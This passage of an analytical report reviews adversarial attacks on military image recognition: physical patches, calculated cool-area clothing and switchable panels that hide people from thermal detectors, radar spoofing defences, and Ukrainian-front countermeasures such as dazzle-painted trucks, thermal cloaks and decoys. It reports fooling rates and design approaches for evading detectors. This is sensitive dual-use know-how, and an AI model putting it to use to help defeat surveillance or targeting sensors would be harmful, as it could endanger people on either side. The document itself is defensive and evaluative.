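| Two-Stream | 94.8% | 83.8% | 52.1% | 41.8% |

These results are far better than the 11.79% that Ye and colleagues' undefended network scored under a smaller change, although the networks and attacks differ. The ship images, from the FUSAR-Ship collection, were hard to classify even without an attack. The defence also lowers accuracy on unaltered MSTAR images, on which ordinary networks score about 99%.

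Wickramasinghe and colleagues also compressed the networks, because satellites and other small platforms have little computing power. Compression made AlexNet about 18 times smaller but lowered its accuracy under attack only from 75.4% to 73.1%.

The attacker in these tests knew the network but kept to the kind of change used in training. A corner reflector instead changes a few pixels by much more than 8/255 and leaves most of the others alone. A network trained against faint changes across the whole image may have no special resistance to a few bright spots. If the developers trained it on simulated reflectors instead, the attacker could recalculate the attack, as with any retrained model. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures*, similarly conclude that adversarial training works well when the defender knows the type of attack, and note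 that the training is slow.

Some networks combine learned features with features calculated from the physics of radar, such as the positions and types of a vehicle's main reflecting points. The survey by Zhou and colleagues describes the hope that this will make recognition more robust and easier to explain. Combining the features is a sensible way to reject pixel changes that no real object could cause. It is less promising against SAIPAS, because a corner reflector is a real reflecting point and its echo obeys the same physics as the vehicle's. To reject the reflector, the software would need a record of where a T-72 has reflecting points, and crews often attach equipment that adds new ones.

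Another approach is to look for signs that someone has altered the image. In Doom and colleagues' experiment, a network trained only on real images used the confidence of its answers to identify spoofed ones with over 95% accuracy. This method required knowing the proportion of spoofed images, which a user in the field would not have. A network specially trained on both kinds of image separated real from spoofed images with over 99.9% accuracy and still identified more than 99.5% of the vehicles.

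Even that accuracy might not be enough where spoofing is rare. If one image in 1,000 is spoofed and the network correctly classifies 99.9% of both spoofed and genuine images, half of its warnings will be false. The published summary does not describe an attacker who adjusted the false echoes until they passed the check. The check looks for calculated echoes, so it might not detect a metal reflector, whose echo is real.

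Several views of the same vehicle could help against an attack like SAIPAS. If the attack has a 69.1% chance of fooling the network in each view and the errors are independent, the chance that it succeeds in all five of five views is 0.691⁵, or about 16%. In the other 84% of cases at least one view gives the right answer, though the software cannot identify which one. Disagreement between the views would still be a useful warning, since a vehicle's type is the same from every angle.

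The views would have to come from well-separated directions, because neighbouring views show the same reflector in almost the same place. A satellite or a circling drone can collect such views, but a missile flying straight at its target cannot. An attacker who expected this defence could look for an arrangement that produces the same wrong label from every side. SAIPAS did not attempt this, so its results do not show how much harder it would be.

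Extra views also help only if the classifier has learned what the vehicle looks like from those angles. Shaya proposes a safeguard that needs no new network. The software compares the radar's known depression angle with the nearest angle in its library for each type of vehicle, and refers the image to a human analyst if the gap is large. An autonomous weapon has no analyst to consult during an attack, so its designers would have to make it break off the attack instead. An enemy who learned of that rule might try to keep the gap large by approaching or tilting the scene, but the depression angle depends mainly on the radar's flight path, so this check is harder to manipulate than the image.

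## Experiments against detectors in thermal cameras

Published attacks on radar-image classifiers have worked only in simulation, but researchers have tested attacks on thermal-camera detectors by filming people wearing specially made patches and clothing. In several of these tests, a detector missed the wearer in more than three-quarters of the images. The detectors were research models and most of the distances were under 10 metres, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to weapons.

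### How a detector finds a person

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects emit, often at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres. Each pixel holds a single brightness value, which depends on the surface's temperature and emissivity. The image has no colour. It also has little fine texture, because heat spreads through materials and thermal sensors usually have fewer pixels than ordinary cameras. A detector must rely mainly on the outline of a warm object and the pattern of warmer and cooler areas inside it.

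A neural network proposes many boxes that might contain a person or a vehicle and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold and removes duplicates. Convolutional networks first respond to small features such as edges, then combine them into larger shapes. Transformers, a newer type, also compare distant parts of the image.

To hide from the detector, a person doesn't have to become as cool as the background. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores of the boxes around the person and t is the threshold, the detector misses the person when

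max(s₁, s₂, …) < t

The fooling rate in these experiments is the share of people the detector misses, and it depends on the detector's confidence threshold. A detector with a threshold of 0.7 misses someone who scores 0.55 but would find them with a threshold of 0.5.

### Bulbs and insulating clothing

A group at Tsinghua University in Beijing carried out the first attacks. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group fooled the YOLOv3 detector in 2021 with a board of small light bulbs, which show up as bright spots in a thermal image. The bulbs needed power, and a flat board works only from a limited range of angles.

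In 2022 the group made clothing with insulating material in a pattern that resembled a QR code. It worked from several angles, but took seven people 15 days to make and looked strange because the insulation was on the outside. Clothing with insulation all over had only a weak effect, probably because a uniformly cool body still has a recognisable human outline. The arrangement of warm and cool areas therefore seems to matter more than the total amount of heat hidden.

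### One patch for every wearer

Researchers had usually calculated infrared patches for a particular person, pose or image. In *Thermal Topology Collapse*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked whether one arrangement of cold patches could work on everyone. Their program drew arrangements onto infrared images of pedestrians and distorted them to imitate movement and folds in clothing. It then repeatedly adjusted the arrangements that lowered the detector's scores most. The attack was black-box because the program used only these scores, but it could query the target detector as often as it needed.

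Hu and colleagues attacked nine detectors in simulation on five image collections, calculating a separate arrangement for each pairing of detector and collection. On the FLIR collection of street scenes, the fooling rate averaged 58.75%, ranging from 89.91% for Faster R-CNN, a convolutional detector, to 20.20% for DETR, a transformer. They suggest that a transformer is harder to fool because it uses the whole image, which dilutes the effect of a local patch.

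The filmed test of the patches covered only YOLOv3 and used 232 images, at distances of 4.8 to 8.4 metres from the camera. The fooling rate was 100% up to 6 metres and 85.29% at 8.4 metres, and the reported overall rate was 92.59%. In simulation on the FLIR images, the patches fooled the same detector only 62.42% of the time. Real conditions normally make an attack harder, so the filmed scenes were probably easier to attack than the FLIR street scenes.

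The study does not report how many people wore the patches, and it has no filmed control with ordinary clothing or randomly placed patches. A control would probably have been useful, because in the simulations the best of the randomly generated arrangements still reached 55.41%.

The patches worked less well on detectors they were not designed for. An arrangement calculated for YOLOv3 fooled that detector in 62.42% of images, Faster R-CNN in 60.20% and DETR in 14.30%. The last two figures may be too high. The 62.42% corresponds to 98 of 157 images and the 60.20% to 59 of 98, so the researchers seem to have tested the other detectors only on images that had already fooled YOLOv3. If so, the rate for Faster R-CNN over all 157 images could be as low as 38%.

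### Clothing designed on a three-dimensional body

To make clothing that would hide its wearer from every side, Zhu, Huang and colleagues built virtual models of a person and a garment, with surfaces taken from real thermal photographs. A program rotated the dressed figure through all angles, placed it in street scenes and calculated an arrangement of cool areas that hid it from YOLOv9. The attack was white-box and used a detection threshold of 0.7. The finished clothing looked ordinary to the eye.

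The researchers filmed eight volunteers turning on the spot 3, 5 or 7 metres from the camera. The volunteers wore ordinary clothing, clothing with randomly placed cool areas or the calculated design. The researchers took 6,000 images from the 100 videos.

| Clothing | Missed in simulation | Missed indoors | Missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.65% | 7.12% | 8.38% |
| Random cool areas | 38.19% | 26.53% | 23.03% |
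| Calculated cool areas | 86.38% | 80.11% | 76.85% |

This is much stronger evidence than the patch experiment, because the random clothing separates the effect of the calculation from the effect of wearing cool material. Outdoors, the calculation added about 54 percentage points. The effect was also only slightly weaker on film than in simulation.

The fooling rate stayed above 74% in sunny, cloudy and foggy weather and in three kinds of landscape. It fell from 83.17% to 77.83% over five hours of wear. When a standing person crossed their arms, covering much of the pattern, the rate fell from 81.06% to 60.79%. It also dropped quickly beyond 8 metres. Hot weather weakened the pattern by reducing the contrast between the cool areas and the body.

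Other detectors were harder to fool. In filmed tests, clothing designed against YOLOv9 fooled YOLOv8 50.11% of the time and DINO, a transformer, 18.55%. Random cool areas had fooled YOLOv9 about a quarter of the time, so the calculation may have added nothing against DINO. (There is no random control for DINO itself.)

The researchers then designed a second garment against three detectors at once. It also fooled two detectors outside that set, YOLOv8 68.33% of the time and DINO 57.29%. One of the three was a transformer, like DINO, which probably helped against DINO. An attacker who doesn't know which detector an enemy uses can therefore recover much of the lost effectiveness by designing against several different types.

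### Surfaces that change their emissivity

A fixed thermal pattern that fools a detector against one background may fail against another. In *AdvDyn*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a wearable panel whose sections change emissivity electrically, so its thermal pattern can change without heating or cooling. Most of the researchers work at China's National University of Defense Technology, and they present the panel as a way to protect military targets.

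In simulation, a fixed version of the pattern fooled YOLOv5 81.18% of the time, compared with 5.43% for a random patch. Its success rate against six other detectors averaged 63% but varied widely. It fooled RetinaNet 85.83% of the time and YOLOv8, a later model in the same family as YOLOv5, only 23.95%.

For the filmed tests, the researchers set the detection threshold at 0.3, which makes hiding harder than the 0.7 used in the clothing experiment. Without a patch, the detector found 98.7% of people at distances of 2 to 8 metres. Indoors, a general fixed patch prevented detection 94.45% of the time. Outdoors, the researchers compared this patch with patterns designed for the countryside or the city, first as fixed patches and then on the switchable panel.

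| Pattern | Fixed patch, countryside | Fixed patch, city | Panel, countryside | Panel, city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 82.42% | 52.78% | not tested | not tested |
| Designed for countryside | 91.18% | 31.03% | 82.35% | 41.67% |
| Designed for city | 68.57% | 80.43% | 68.63% | 56.25% |

If a wearer spends equal time in both settings, switching the panel's pattern to suit each one gives an average fooling rate of 69%, compared with about 62% for keeping either pattern throughout. But the general fixed patch averaged 68%, so the electronic panel did only slightly better than a well-designed static patch. The panel had fewer sections than the fixed patches, which may have limited its patterns.

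The study's abstract gives a rate of up to 91.55% for dynamic patches, but that figure is in none of its result tables. The highest rate for the panel itself is 82.35%. The study does not give the number of wearers.

A switchable panel has to match the background that the enemy's camera records, and the wearer may not know what that background is. A person standing in a street can appear against a wall from one direction and a park from another. Chen and colleagues leave automatic selection of the pattern to future work.

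### Detectors that combine visible and thermal images

An ordinary camera could expose someone who is hidden only in the thermal image. But a designer can alter both images at once, just as the makers of Russia's decoy drones supply both a radar echo and an engine sound. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), from the Tsinghua group that developed the bulbs and the insulating clothing, describes a garment designed to do this. Each small area of the garment carries either a colour or a change in heat radiation, so the program that calculated the pattern had to divide a limited surface between the two.

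The team tested four ways of combining the images:

- Early fusion merges the two images before the network looks for objects.
- Mid fusion extracts features from each image separately and then merges them.
- Late fusion merges the two sets of detections.
- Independent detectors each process one image and do not share information.

With a threshold of 0.6, the average fooling rate was 99.6% in simulation and 71.0% in filmed tests. This drop of 29 percentage points is much larger than the 6 to 10 points lost with the thermal-only clothing. One plausible reason is that the printed colours and the heat pattern can each differ from the simulation.

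Combining cameras can still make hiding harder. Suppose either of two detectors can raise the alarm, and each misses a person wearing the clothing 80% of the time. Both will miss the person 64% of the time if their errors are independent, but closer to 80% of the time if the same poses and angles hide the person from both cameras.

*Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) describes a different attack on detectors that combine visible and thermal images. These detectors rely on an object being in the same place in both images. The attack shifts the thermal pattern relative to the visible one, so the detector no longer matches them correctly. However, the program predicts the thermal pattern from paired example images rather than calculating how a surface would emit heat, so a real patch may look different from the prediction.

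Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, suggest treating disagreement between the visible and thermal images as a warning sign. This could expose an attack that moves the two patterns apart or hides a person in only one image. It would miss clothing that hides the wearer in both, because neither detector would detect a person and their results would not disagree.

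### From research detectors to military sensors

None of these experiments used a military sensor. A weapon's sensor may be much further from the target, view it from above and track it for many seconds as it moves. Its detection threshold may also differ, which alone can change the result completely.

Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, found that lowering the detection threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 could reduce the fooling rate of earlier infrared attacks from over 90% to below 20%. They developed a heat-blocking patch with a calculated outline and tested it against the YOLOv3 detector by filming a person with the patch walking from 45 to 15 metres from the camera.

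| Distance | Missed at threshold 0.5 | Missed at threshold 0.3 | Missed at threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–45 m | 100% | 92% | 10% |
| 25–35 m | 88% | 60% | 11% |
| 15–25 m | 31% | 16% | 4% |

At 35 to 45 metres, the detector never found the person with a threshold of 0.5 but found them 90% of the time with a threshold of 0.1. A military user who expects such patches could lower the threshold and accept more false alarms. How many more depends on the detector.

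Yong and colleagues also measured average precision in simulation, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds. The patch lowered it only from 1.0 to 0.91 for YOLOv3, so most of the hidden people still scored higher than the false detections. For Faster R-CNN it fell to 0.21. Lowering the threshold would therefore let YOLOv3 detect most of the hidden people with few false alarms, but would cause many false alarms with Faster R-CNN.

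This patch worked better at longer distances, whereas the clothing designed on a body model failed beyond 8 metres. A single large shape probably survives blurring better than many small areas. The distances in metres are also hard to compare, because a detector's view of a person depends on the lens as well. For a person of height H at distance R, and a camera with N pixels across a field of view of θ radians, the person's height in the image is approximately

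H × N / (R × θ) pixels

A thermal camera with 640 pixels across a 45-degree view (illustrative values) records a person 1.75 metres tall as about 204 pixels high at 7 metres and only 5 at 300 metres. A telephoto lens with a 5-degree view gives 43 pixels at 300 metres, the same as the wide lens at 33 metres. A long-range military sensor could therefore record enough detail for some patterns to work, but the tests at 3 to 8 metres are a poor guide to which patterns those would be.

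A drone's camera is harder to fool. From directly overhead, it records mostly the head and shoulders, while these attacks alter mainly the torso. Crossed arms lowered the clothing's fooling rate by about 20 percentage points, so a steep downward view might lower it more. Chen and colleagues mention tests from 45 and 60 degrees above, but they don't report separate fooling rates for those angles in their result tables.

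Longer observation usually makes detection more likely. Dela Cruz and colleagues, who reviewed attacks on civilian surveillance, point out that hiding from a detector in one image may achieve little if the system finds the person again in later ones. Suppose the detector misses a wearer in 80% of images and its errors are independent. The chance that it misses the wearer in all of ten images is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, so a weapon that needs only one detection would find the wearer 89% of the time.

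A weapon that requires at least five detections in ten images would find the same wearer only 3% of the time. Designers use such rules to reject false alarms, but here the rule would help the wearer avoid detection. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because someone who keeps the same pose at the same angle will tend to stay hidden. The share of images missed is therefore not enough to determine how long a person would remain undetected.

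Tracking software can also use movement. A warm object crossing a cool field stands out from one image to the next even if the detector does not recognise it as a person. This may be enough for a weapon to track the object, but a weapon that attacks only recognised categories would still have to classify it.

As with radar images, the attacker does not know the detector or the secret data it was trained on, so an attack will probably lose at least as much effectiveness against it as against unseen research models. The sensor may also work at a different wavelength. Chen and colleagues designed their panel for 8 to 14 micrometres, but some cooled missile seekers are most sensitive at 4 to 5, where the same pattern may look different.

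All of these filmed tests used people as targets. Chen and colleagues mention earlier work on infrared stickers for cars, but a running vehicle has a hot engine, exhaust and wheels that are hard to hide with a pattern on its surface. The results for clothing therefore can't simply be applied to trucks or tanks.

### Training detectors to resist

Simple defences have done little to stop the clothing from fooling detectors. Zhu, Huang and colleagues tested nine defences in simulation, including smoothing the image, erasing parts of it and searching for suspicious patches. The best was adversarial training, which reduced the fooling rate from 86.38% to 75.10%. They trained the detector on one attacked image for every nine clean ones, because a larger share lowered its average precision on clean images by more than 10%.

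Adversarial training worked much better against the universal patches. Hu and colleagues retrained YOLOv3 with five attacked images for every clean one, and the fooling rate fell from 86.21% to 28.16%. When they recalculated the patches against the retrained detector, the rate rose to 36.89%. Another defence, digitally repairing the image, left the rate at 66.09%. Training may have helped more here than against the clothing because a much larger share of the images were attacked. The study does not report the retrained detector's accuracy on clean images, so it is unclear whether the training reduced it.

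In *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling*, Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce that drawback using the physics of heat radiation. The brightness of a car or a person in a thermal image changes with the weather and the time of day, but the ranking of object types by brightness often stays the same. Their method uses this ranking to choose which training images to emphasize.

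For each image, a program ranks the background and the types of object by average brightness. It then makes a second ranking from the areas where the detector places those objects. If K is the number of categories ranked and d is the difference between a category's two ranks, the agreement between the rankings is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

The value is 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With four categories, swapping two neighbours gives ρ = 1 − 6 × 2 / 60 = 0.8. The training program then multiplies the image's detection error by

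w = 1 − ln(0.5ρ + 1)

This weight ranges from about 0.59 for perfect agreement to 1.69 for complete disagreement, so images that the detector misreads physically can count nearly three times as much as those it reads correctly. A second, smaller adjustment gives more weight to images whose brightness order is stable across the collection.

The table gives mAP50 scores, out of 100, on a collection of street scenes with six types of object, including people, cars, buses and trucks. The attack changed every pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. "Adversarial" refers to SALC, an existing adversarial training method, and the last two columns add the heat-radiation ranking to SALC.

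| Detector | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, attacked | With heat ranking, clean | With heat ranking, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 78.3 | 13.8 | 67.6 | 56.7 | 72.4 | 61.9 |
| YOLOv8 | 81.6 | 11.8 | 71.2 | 61.3 | 73.9 | 69.9 |
| DINO | 86.9 | 15.3 | 74.4 | 63.7 | 81.6 | 69.8 |

Adversarial training lowered the scores on clean images by about 10 to 13 points. The ranking recovered between 3 and 7 of those points and also improved the scores under attack. Training time per round rose by about 4%, and the finished detector runs as fast as before.

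The defended detectors could still perform worse than undefended ones in ordinary bad conditions. On blurred images, YOLOv8 scored 57.3 after ordinary training, 43.9 after adversarial training and 52.4 with the ranking added. A military user who expects fog or a dirty lens more often than a calculated attack might reasonably prefer the undefended detector.

Most of the attacks in this study altered pixels digitally, but Zhao and colleagues also tested an infrared patch attack on images of pedestrians that the detector had found with high confidence. The attack fooled the detector with the heat ranking 65.63% of the time, and the one with adversarial training alone about 71% of the time. Resistance to faint changes across the whole image therefore gave little protection against strong changes to a few areas. Detectors of radar images may have the same weakness.

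The ranking also depends on the usual order of brightness. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that extreme temperatures can change that order, and that a hot object covering much of the target can cause errors. A truck can be cooler than the ground when parked in the morning and much hotter after an hour of driving, so a detector for military vehicles would need training images from both conditions.

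## Paint, thermal cloaks and dummy soldiers against drones in Ukraine

In the thermal-camera experiments, researchers designed clothing and patches against detectors they could study, but soldiers in Ukraine have had to improvise against drones whose software they have never seen. Russian forces have laid tyres on bombers, painted stripes on trucks and dressed mannequins as soldiers. Infantry on both sides wear cloaks that hide body heat. Photographs and videos show all of these, but nobody has published figures on how any of them affected a drone's recognition software, and often a person rather than software was looking for the target.

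### How much the drones decide for themselves

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) found that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale. Both sides mainly had machine vision. An operator picked a target on the screen, the drone stored its image, and the software kept steering towards that image even if jamming cut the radio link. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says such systems typically do not find, select and attack targets on their own. Of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine ordered in 2024, only 10,000 definitely used AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

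Drones often failed at even the simpler task. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer said that the cameras on small front-line drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away, and that the drones had trouble following moving targets.

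There may have been early exceptions. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) covers an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024.

By late 2026 drones that recognise targets were common. The best known is the Hornet, an American-made drone reported to cost about $6,000, which Ukraine uses against trucks far behind the front. In September 2026, 24 Канал reported that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 of them in three months (*ЗСУ масовано запускають мілдстрайк Hornet по росіянах*). According to *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), which relies partly on Russian examinations of wreckage, the software marks the objects it has recognised on the operator's screen, the operator chooses one, and the drone dives at it.

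An officer of Ukraine's Azov corps told Altman (2026), in *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, that the Hornet can also recognise and attack a target automatically, but that the corps' policy leaves the decision to a person. Brave1, a Ukrainian government programme for military technology, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that a human always authorises strikes. The defence ministry's description, reported in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026), is less clear about whether a human does so. According to the ministry, an operator flies the drone to a chosen area, where onboard systems take over both navigation and targeting. If the policy holds, the Hornet is not an autonomous weapon as Ukraine uses it, but it could become one without new hardware.

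Russia appears to have gone further by using drones that choose their own final targets. On 6 July 2026 a drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. According to Meduza's (2026) summary of a *New York Times* investigation, such drones are believed to fly towards a place chosen by an operator, such as a petrol station, and then use their training to pick a target there, such as propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, quoted in The Insider, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. The published evidence is indirect, because the wreckage that reporters photographed came from other drones in the attack. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator.

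### Tyres on bombers

The first of these measures appeared before such drones were common. A satellite image from 28 August 2023 shows a Russian Tu-95 bomber at the Engels-2 air base with car or truck tyres covering its wings and the top of its fuselage. Later images show tyres on other types of aircraft. Russia also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac.

Some observers thought the tyres were armour against small drones. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggested that they might instead confuse missiles that find targets by matching images, but noted that nobody knew how well this worked. Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow and SCALP cruise missiles, which use infrared images to find the target at the end of their flight.

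A missile of this kind can compare its camera image with a stored picture. One common measure of similarity is the correlation between them. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the brightness of the same pixel in the two images, and ā and b̄ are the averages, it is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[ Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)² ]

A perfect match gives a correlation of r = 1. If tyres replace a share p of the bomber's image with an unrelated pattern of similar brightness and contrast, r falls to about 1 − p. Tyres over 40% of the bomber would reduce r to about 0.6. The missile might still accept that score if nothing else in view matched better, so the result also depends on the threshold its designers chose.

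In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in a public discussion of AI that "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty" recognising an aircraft from above when it has tyres on its wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) treated this as official confirmation of its theory. Moore's remark is good evidence that an American official with access to military AI considered the effect real, but Moore gave no detection rates and did not describe a missile that had missed because of tyres.

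Tyres have an advantage over paint because they are separate objects that warm and cool at their own rate, so they can alter an infrared image as well as a visible one.

### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, as Ukraine stepped up its attacks on supply roads, pictures of Russian trucks with bold white markings began to circulate on social media. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) identifies Ural and KAMAZ trucks in two patterns, one like zebra stripes and the other with leaf-like swirls. The paint covers most of each truck's outside, including the wheels. It resembles the "dazzle" patterns that the British navy introduced in 1917 to make it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed.

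Russian military channels on Telegram described the paint as protection against AI-assisted drones. The timing fits that explanation, but the pictures do not show what the paint is for.

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the stripes may work better than many people realise. They push a truck "out of distribution", meaning it no longer looks like the images the classifier was trained on. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy agreed that patterns missing from the training data would affect the detector. Neither reported a test on striped trucks.

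Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, dismissed the zebra paint on Russian vehicles. "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as," he said on 3 June, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). Kolesnyk gave no figures, and pictures of the vehicles had been circulating for only a few days. Commanders also have a reason to tell the enemy that a countermeasure is useless.

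These two views are compatible because Humphreys was describing a classifier and Kolesnyk was describing crews. Humphreys also said a person can easily recognise a striped truck. How much the paint helps therefore depends on how closely a person is watching.

Suppose the software marks a truck with probability s, and the operator notices an unmarked truck with probability h. The chance that one or the other finds it is

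s + (1 − s) × h

The table assumes that the software marks 90% of ordinary trucks but only 40% of striped ones. All the values are illustrative.

| Who is watching | Ordinary truck found | Striped truck found |
|---|---|---|
| One operator per drone, who notices 80% of unmarked trucks | 98% | 88% |
| One operator for several drones, who notices 20% | 92% | 52% |
| Nobody | 90% | 40% |

With one operator per drone, crews would still find nearly nine in ten striped trucks and might reasonably conclude that the paint had failed. But if an operator relied on the software to watch several drones, the same paint would nearly halve the number of trucks found. The Azov officer cited the ability to launch several drones at once as a benefit of automation, so stripes could become more useful as Ukraine automates more.

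The Hornet also has little time to notice an unmarked truck. Shumlianskyi says the drone cruises at 100 to 120 km/h and its cameras pick up targets at an average of 300 to 500 metres. At those speeds and distances, it passes over a stationary truck 9 to 18 seconds after the truck comes within range.

However, bold white stripes attract the human eye. In the first row of the table, the paint would give no net benefit if the operator noticed 97% of unmarked striped trucks instead of 80%. Newdick adds that developers could train a drone to search for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

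Paint also does little against a thermal camera, especially at longer wavelengths, where the image depends mainly on the heat of the engine, exhaust and tyres. This may not have mattered much against the Hornet in mid-2026. Shumlianskyi reports that it normally carries two daytime cameras, and that Russian sources had described a thermal camera only as an experiment. The defence ministry says the Hornet's AI tells real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, but a Hornet without a thermal camera can't use heat.

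Stripes probably don't protect a target once the drone has locked on. The software then follows the image it has just stored, stripes included, and their strong contrast may make the target easier to track.

### Thermal cloaks

A thermal cloak keeps body heat from reaching the outer surface that a drone's camera detects. Cooperativa.cl's *Capas antidrones ayudan a hacer "invisibles" a los soldados ucranianos* (2026) reports that Ukrainian volunteers make the cloaks for soldiers who must walk for hours or days to reach their positions under constant observation, and that the cloaks save lives by making their wearers invisible to Russian drones.

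Video often shows Russian thermal cloaks making soldiers easier to detect. Euromaidan Press (2025) describes footage from near Lyman in which cloaked Russian soldiers were clearly visible to Ukrainian drones because the cloaks created cold spots against warmer ground. "Because of the contrast, it makes them more acquirable than less," said Hamish de Bretton-Gordon, a former British Army colonel.

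A thermal camera records differences in radiation, so a cold patch stands out almost as much as a warm one. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a perfect emitter at 17 °C radiates about 401 watts per square metre. A surface 10 degrees warmer radiates 58 watts more, and one 10 degrees colder radiates 53 watts less. The outside of a cloak can easily look colder than the ground at night, because soil and trees stay warm from the day while a thin sheet cools quickly, and a surface with low emissivity also reflects the cold sky. A cloak that matches the ground at dusk may therefore be too cold or too warm a few hours later.

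How well a cloak hides a soldier depends partly on its quality. Trench Art describes a Russian assault group with two kinds of blanket. The more expensive one roughly matched the background, while the cheaper one appeared as a black square among grey trees and grass. Some Russian suits reportedly sold online for $47. Soldiers also made mistakes. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, described Russian troops who did not understand their equipment, and some left their arms, legs or heads exposed.

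Other reports suggest that the cloaks can work. In August 2025 DeepState, a group of Ukrainian military analysts, said that Russia had expanded their use and that the cloaks let soldiers infiltrate at night (Petrenko, *Russians scale up use of "stealth cloaks" to attack at night*, 2025). This is more persuasive than a maker's claim, because DeepState had no reason to praise Russian equipment. In November 2026 a Ukrainian battalion commander near Dobropillia described Russians moving alone or in pairs under such cloaks (ForUA, *Антитепловізійні плащі й тумани*, 2026). Autumn fog helped them, probably because it obscures the view of daytime cameras, which a thermal cloak does not affect. According to the article, these groups move slowly, and Ukrainian troops track and stop them.

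A soldier hidden in one kind of image can still be obvious in another. Euromaidan Press' *A Russian soldier dressed as a penguin* describes a man who was barely visible to a drone's thermal camera but was attacked anyway. The outlet thinks the Ukrainians may have spotted him with an ordinary daylight camera.

This footage cannot show how often cloaks work. Drone crews can publish videos only of soldiers they have found, so successful cloaks go unrecorded. Combat reports about flares have a similar gap.

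The reports also concern people watching a screen rather than detection software. An operator who sees a black square moving along a tree line can guess what it is, but a detector trained on warm human figures may not recognise it. A loose blanket also hides more of the body's outline than the insulating clothing used in the laboratory tests. It might therefore work better against software than against people, but nobody has published a test of this with military cloaks.

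### Dummy soldiers, launchers and tanks

Stripes and cloaks are meant to make drones miss real targets, but late in 2026 Russia was also setting up decoys. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) describes footage of mannequins in military gear at improvised roadside positions in occupied territory, imitating the mobile teams that Russia posts to shoot down drones. Analysts at Exilenova+, the Telegram channel that published the footage, said the dummies were "likely" meant to counter drones that find and attack targets by themselves.

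The explanation is plausible. Ukraine had attacked real fire teams on these roads, and Shumlianskyi reports that Hornets sometimes switched from another target to infantry, which suggests that soldiers may be on the drone's target list. But even if the mannequins don't affect any classifier, they could still deceive a human operator, who might attack them or send drones down another road because this one looked defended.

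A person or a program could mistake a mannequin for a soldier from a few hundred metres away. With a camera that has 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view (illustrative values), a figure 1.75 metres tall is only about 8 pixels high at 400 metres. At that size the face and hands are invisible, and the main clues are posture, clothing and movement. A thermal camera would distinguish the two better, because an unheated mannequin has no body heat.

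Other dummies clearly target human observers. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*, from 2 December 2026, reports that Ukraine's 42nd Brigade found and filmed a dummy of a mobile launcher called the Kozerog. According to the brigade's spokesperson, Oleksii Falin, Russian troops leave such dummies visible and hide the real weapon nearby. Ukrainian drone crews searching for the source of Russian artillery fire may find the dummy first and stop looking.

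Falin also described a damaged tank that Russian troops had camouflaged to look like the one that had fired, while the working tank stood in a better-hidden shelter nearby. Because the decoy was a real tank, it had the right shape and surface. Of the indicators that Ukraine's defence ministry lists, only heat could expose it, and the sun also warms a damaged tank's hull.

All of these decoys were reported because Ukrainian troops recognised them. The reports prove that Russia uses dummies, but they cannot show how many drones and shells Ukraine has wasted on dummies its troops did not recognise.

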